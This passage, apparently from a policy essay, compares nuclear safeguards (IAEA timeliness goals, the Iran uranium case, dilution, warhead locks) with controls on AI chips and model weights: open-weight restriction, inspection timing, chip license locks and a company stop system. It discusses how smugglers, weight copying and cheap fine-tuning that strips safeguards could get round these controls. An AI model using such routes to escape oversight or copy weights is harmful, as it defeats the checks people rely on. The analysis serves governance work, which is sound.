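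Other harms require only one good answer from a model. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen are just as harmful whether the model that wrote them ran on 16 chips or 16,000. Malware can spread by itself once a model has written it. AISI's longest hacking tests allowed a model 100 million tokens, which a pair of servers could generate in under six hours. At the developers' advertised prices, such a test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for similar closed models. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through a simulated attack on a company network, but better models may be able to complete one at similarly low prices.

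Even where scale matters, the hardware limit weakens over time. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Competition between sellers explains part of that drop, so the hardware requirement has probably fallen more slowly than the price. If that requirement fell by only a factor of three each year, a million agents of today's quality would need about 2,000 H100s after four years. Smaller models can also take over routine parts of the work. A model with a billion weights could screen the same billion people's messages on about 300 H100s and pass the interesting ones to a larger model.

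Defenders benefit from the same improvements, and whoever has the most chips can still run the most agents. Chip controls can preserve that advantage if they work, but they do not work very well now. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025, which could run about 4 million agents on the assumptions above.

### Whether to restrict open weights

If hardware cannot prevent small-scale misuse, the remaining option is to keep the most dangerous weights from becoming public. The main reason to do so, given in AISI's account of the risk, is that a release is permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but with an open model it can only warn people.

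But open models have benefits that closed ones cannot easily match. Hospitals and governments can run them without sending data to anyone, and the provider cannot change or withdraw them. AISI itself uses them for safety research that requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. A license keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

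Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the most direct case against restricting open weights. Most countries cannot train large models. Only 39 have public cloud data centers, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so many countries would have to rent a foreign model if they had no open one. Gomes argues that restriction would push users toward unapproved tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules, where inspectors would see less. Restriction would also not prevent other ways of misusing a model. For example, researchers used OpenAI's own customization service to remove the safeguards of one of its closed models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

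The evidence for displacement is fairly weak. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That shows how readily people ignore rules against a convenient chatbot that already exists, but not that they would find a substitute for a model nobody had published. The point about closed models is correct, but OpenAI can inspect what customers upload to its customization service and close their accounts, which it can't do once someone has downloaded a model.

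Gomes would build rules into the chips instead of relying on restrictions. The chips would record large training runs, check in with an authority at intervals, and run the most capable models only as approved copies on approved machines. Gomes accepts that older chips would escape these rules for years, but argues that governance can still work by covering new hardware, as the phase-out of leaded gasoline did. This argument is reasonable for training, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but it fails for running a single copy, because someone who has downloaded a model needs only 16 of the tens of millions of H100e already in use.

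Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that if a free, open model a few months behind the best is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, governments will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and controlling chips will achieve less. This is probably right about the chips needed for training, but good free models may well increase demand for the chips needed to run them, as the traffic at Fireworks suggests.

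Developers can also try to make a model safer before they publish it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed only a small part of the improvement. Restoring missing knowledge takes more effort than removing a model's refusals, but a determined user could train the model on similar material.

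Another compromise is to delay publication until defenders have had time to use an equally capable closed model, but this would work only if developers in every leading country did the same. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. A purely American ban would have kept Ergo off the internet in December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead of Ergo, would still have been available from China.

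## Detecting a breach in time and undoing it

Inspectors can deter a government from cheating only if they would detect it while other countries could still respond. They can give more warning when a breach takes longer, and that warning is more useful if someone can reverse the breach afterwards.

### How quickly nuclear inspectors have to notice

The IAEA sets a timeliness goal for each kind of nuclear material, which is the longest it wants to go without noticing that a state has suddenly removed a significant quantity. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for either material inside used reactor fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency can set longer goals for countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

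These goals are based on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for their pure compounds. Material in used fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The estimates assume that the state has already built the plants it needs, practiced on substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. They exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

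*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. The two don't match for the most dangerous material. A state that had prepared everything could remove uranium metal the day after a monthly visit and finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. Inspectors have also missed their own timeliness goals. In 2000 they fully met them at 85 percent of the facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and partly met them at another 7 percent, according to FDD (2017), a Washington research group.

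A state with only low-enriched uranium also needs time to enrich enough of it for one bomb. This is called the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that breakout would take about a year, up from two or three months.

Breakout time falls steeply as the starting material becomes more enriched. Producing one significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 5,400 units of separative work starting from natural uranium, but only about 60 units starting from 60 percent enriched uranium (if the waste contains 20 percent uranium-235). A plant that would need a year to do this from natural uranium could therefore do it from 60 percent in about four days, plus the time to rearrange its pipes and fill its machines.

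### The breakout time of a training run

The same calculation works for chips. The reference run occupies 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so

days needed = 2.9 million ÷ number of H100s.

| H100s available | Time for the reference run | Time after a year, if training becomes three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 360 days | 120 days |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 30 days |
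| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |
| 1 million | 3 days | 1 day |

The largest clusters would take somewhat longer, because chips spend more time waiting for each other as a cluster grows. Even so, the biggest data centers of 2026 could exceed a training limit faster than a prepared state could shape uranium metal into bomb parts. The last column also means that an AI inspectorate would have to make its visits more frequent each year, whereas the IAEA can keep the same schedule for decades.

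If inspectors arrive without warning, on average once a month, the chance that at least one visit happens during a breach depends on how long the breach lasts.

| Breach | Duration | Chance of a visit before it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts | 3 to 12 months | 95 percent or more |
| Turning highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts | 7 to 10 days | 21 to 28 percent |
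| Forbidden training run on 32,000 H100s | 90 days | 95 percent |
| The same run on a million H100s | 3 days | 9 percent |
| Taking 32,000 H100s to a hidden site and training there | More than 90 days | More than 95 percent |
| Copying a trillion-weight model | 13 minutes | 0.03 percent |

These figures are upper limits, since a visit helps only if the inspectors recognize what they see. Inspectors would easily notice 32,000 missing chips. The chips could cross a border within days, well before the next count, but the thief would still have to install them and train a model for three months. Stolen plutonium gives the same kind of warning, because it goes missing before it becomes a weapon.

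Inspectors could not realistically visit the million-chip site often enough to catch a training run in time. They would need instruments that report continuously, like the enrichment monitor at Natanz, or a lock that stops the chips automatically. Snapshots like those Shavit proposes would expose the run only after the model existed, though the prospect of exposure could still deter a government that fears punishment.

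A model can be copied too fast for any schedule of inspections to catch the copying in time. A quick alarm would still help defenders start fixing the weaknesses the model might exploit, but it would not help anyone get the model back.

### Iran since June 2025

Nuclear inspectors can also lose track of what they monitor. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on June 13. They never went, because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined on June 22.

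On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved. The IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes this exchange. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

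In a November report with the same title, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms and inferred the rest from operating records. About 42 kilograms at that level contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so the stock was enough for about ten bombs. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, considers it likely that the stock survived the June strikes.

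The one month allowed by the goal ran out in July 2025. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures. Inspectors visited several undamaged sites that autumn, but Iran did not let them into the bombed ones. In November, the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the bombed sites.

The position has since worsened. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its highly enriched uranium. Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).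 Inspectors had still not visited the sites by November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant.

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program, and wants guarantees that the IAEA's information will stay confidential. Iran has an obvious interest in delay, and its safeguards agreement does not let it suspend inspections. But its complaint has some merit, because a precise list of where nuclear material is would also help an air force choose targets. A chip registry that recorded the site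 and rack of every chip would raise the same fear, at least in countries that expect an attack.

### What it would take to find the uranium

To restore its knowledge, the IAEA first needs a special report from Iran on what happened to the material and the damaged plants. Inspectors would then have to visit the sites, find the cylinders of uranium gas, check any seals that survived, and measure the contents. If they found 440 kilograms at the expected enrichment, they could restore most of that knowledge in a few weeks. If bombs had burst some of the cylinders, the uranium would have leaked and reacted with moisture, and nobody could weigh it accurately in the rubble.

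Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). PBS reports that commercial satellite images had already shown regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. But the cylinders are small enough to carry in a car, so Iran could have moved some of them without anyone seeing. The agency also still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. A small working plant could enrich uranium from 60 to 90 percent.

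The uranium should be easier to account for than Iran's centrifuges, whose monitoring record has been incomplete since Iran removed the agency's cameras in 2022. Inspectors had measured nearly all of the uranium shortly before they lost access, so they know how much to look for.

The Iranian case weakens the claim that uranium is controllable simply because it is physical. Inspectors have not seen the best-known stock of highly enriched uranium in any non-nuclear-weapon state for almost eighteen months, and the bombing that destroyed Iran's enrichment plants also ended the inspections. Still, every cylinder that inspectors find reduces the amount that is missing, and the same 440.9 kilograms cannot be both in a tunnel at Isfahan and in a secret workshop. A search for a leaked model has no such fixed total, so finding a hundred copies would not show that fewer were left to find.

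### Diluting the uranium

Once inspectors have found highly enriched uranium, engineers can make it much less dangerous by mixing it with natural uranium. To dilute 440.9 kilograms from 60 percent enrichment to 4.5 percent, Iran would have to add about 6.5 tonnes of natural uranium, which would produce 6.9 tonnes of ordinary reactor material.

In RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026), Matthew Sharp, a former American official, said that if inspectors measured the ingredients before the mixing, they could easily calculate what the product should be. If Iran did the mixing alone and then presented the product, inspectors would find it much harder to know whether all the highly enriched uranium had gone in. In June 2025 Iran also held about 6 tonnes of uranium enriched up to 5 percent, and the agency has lost track of much of that as well. Iran could use some of it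 to make up the expected 6.9 tonnes and keep back enough 60 percent enriched uranium for a bomb.

Dilution can be reversed, but only slowly. Enriching the diluted uranium to 90 percent again would take about 1,100 units of separative work for each bomb (with waste at 1 percent), compared with 60 before dilution. The plant that needed four days would need eleven weeks. American officials therefore regard dilution inside Iran as a minimum and want the uranium shipped abroad as well. Iran's security chief has ruled that out, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

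The method has worked on a far larger scale. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its dismantled warheads, enough for about 20,000 bombs, and sold the product to the United States as reactor fuel. American monitors visited the Russian plants and had instruments on the pipes where the two streams of gas mixed. The fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity for years before the program ended in 2013, and burning it in reactors made the dilution permanent.

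Plutonium has been harder to get rid of. Engineers can't dilute it with a harmless isotope, as they do with uranium-235, and chemists can separate it again from most other materials. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, and in 2018 the United States canceled its plant for turning the plutonium into reactor fuel, which had run billions of dollars over budget. But governments can keep plutonium in a guarded vault while they decide what to do with it.

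### Removing chips

Chips are easier to destroy than plutonium. An inspector could confirm a chip's identity from a cryptographically signed reply, then watch it go into a shredder. Destroying the 32,000 H100s of the reference run would waste nearly $1 billion at $30,000 each, so most governments would prefer to seize them or put them under seal. Iran similarly stored about two-thirds of its centrifuges under IAEA monitoring as part of the 2015 deal. Storage makes an agreement easier to reach because the owner loses nothing permanently, but the owner can also break the seals and start again. Neither destruction nor storage works where the local government protects the chips, since American police, for example, cannot seize a smuggled chip in Shenzhen.

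Some smuggled chips will drop out of use even if no one recovers them. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so any highly enriched uranium stolen in the 1960s would still work in a bomb. An AI chip may last five to ten years before it fails or costs more to run than to replace, and it becomes less important before then as the world's stock grows. The 660,000 H100e that smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025 were about 3 percent of that stock. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the same chips will be about half a percent of it by the end of 2027.

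This helps keep a rival from catching up, because the rival's old chips fall further behind everyone else's new ones, but it does little to prevent a particular dangerous capability. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a chip that still works after two years can do what took nine chips at the start, so the missing chips become more dangerous in absolute terms until they wear out.

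### Proving that a file is gone

A developer can prove that one storage drive no longer holds a model. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the drive, then asks for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so if a one-terabyte drive returns a full terabyte of it, the drive has no room for anything else. The method is sound in principle, but the inspector has to know the drive's true capacity and make sure that the returned data comes from that drive alone.

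Confirming that a model has been erased from one drive proves nothing about other drives. A company that serves a popular model may have 10,000 copies in memory at once, besides backups and the checkpoints from training. If its engineers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing any given copy in memory, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. If the IAEA missed one ten-thousandth of Iran's 60 percent uranium, Iran would be left with 44 grams, too little for a bomb. But a single surviving copy of a model is complete, and its owner can make 10,000 more from it.

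The nearest nuclear precedent for deleting a model is South Africa, which gave up its six nuclear bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991. It melted down the uranium and shredded the weapon designs. IAEA inspectors later went through years of plant records and concluded that the amount of uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. For the designs, they had to rely largely on South Africa's word and on the fact that the designs could not be used to build a bomb without uranium. A treaty that required governments to delete a model would have to rely on their word alone, because anyone with two servers could use a remaining copy.

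There are reasons to order a model's deletion even though an inspectorate could never confirm that the model no longer existed. Governments could punish people who kept a copy, and a company with a great deal to lose might delete everything. An order would also stop the model from being sold openly, which would end most of its use.

### Locks on warheads

If some breaches are too fast to catch and impossible to undo, it makes sense to build the control into the object itself. The United States did this with nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock inside a warhead that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, after members of Congress had found allied jets carrying American bombs and guarded by only one American sentry.

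Later versions of the lock disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. Engineers put the lock deep inside the warhead, so a thief would have to take much of the warhead apart to get around it. The lock only has to delay the thief until the owner can recover the weapon, and to leave nothing of value except the fissile material.

Such a lock suits an owner who fears thieves, but it is much less welcome when someone else supplies it. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. American press reports in 2007 said that Pakistani officials were wary of American technology in their warheads because it might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

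### Locks on chips

The closest equivalent for chips is an expiring license. The security blocks in Petrie's design could enforce one because each block controls some of the circuits the chip needs to work, as Ansari explains.

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority returns a license that contains this number and an allowance of computation, signed with the authority's secret key.
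3. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the factory wrote permanently into its circuits.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new license.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. Someone could carry the messages in and out on a drive, so the chip would not have to be online.

A license that expires works better against smugglers than a command to switch off. A smuggler can block the command by unplugging the network cable, but a chip stops working if the authority doesn't renew its license. The length of the license limits the damage. If 32,000 H100s disappeared with a week left on their licenses, they could complete about 8 percent of the reference run, while with 90 days left they could complete all of it.

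None of these on-chip controls is available yet, and an assessment by Barnett and colleagues, cited by Ansari, found no functional prototypes. An attacker would need to defeat many of Petrie's thousands of blocks, but each one sits exposed on the surface of the chip. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world. That is easier to protect physically, but one successful attack defeats it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Locks on new chips would also not affect the tens of millions of H100e already sold.

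A chip lock has to be stronger than a warhead's permissive action link to do the same job, even though breaking it gains the attacker much less. A warhead's owner wants the lock to work, but the owner of a licensed chip may have strong reason to break it and can take as long as necessary in a private laboratory.

Licenses would also create new ways to cause harm. Anyone who stole the signing key could license any number of smuggled chips. Disrupting the licensing service could stop data centers that hospitals, banks and armies depend on, and if licenses lasted a week, this would take at most a week. Longer licenses reduce that danger but give a smuggler more time to use the chips.

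Governments would find it hardest to agree on who signs the licenses. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing, but if one signature were enough, each could license its own chips without limit. A group of five countries might share the key so that any three could sign, but the United States and China would then have to trust the other three more than they trust each other. A treaty lock would also be a kill switch, and suspected kill switches already cause distrust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked and disabled remotely, and Nvidia answered that its chips contained no such switches.

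A stop is much simpler inside one company. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A 10-gigabit link carries about 44 gigabytes in that time, or 4 percent of a trillion-weight model, so a similar stop on outgoing traffic could interrupt a theft if an alarm went off at once. OpenAI can build such a system because it controls the machines and wants the order to work, but it cannot halt a copy running on someone else's machines.
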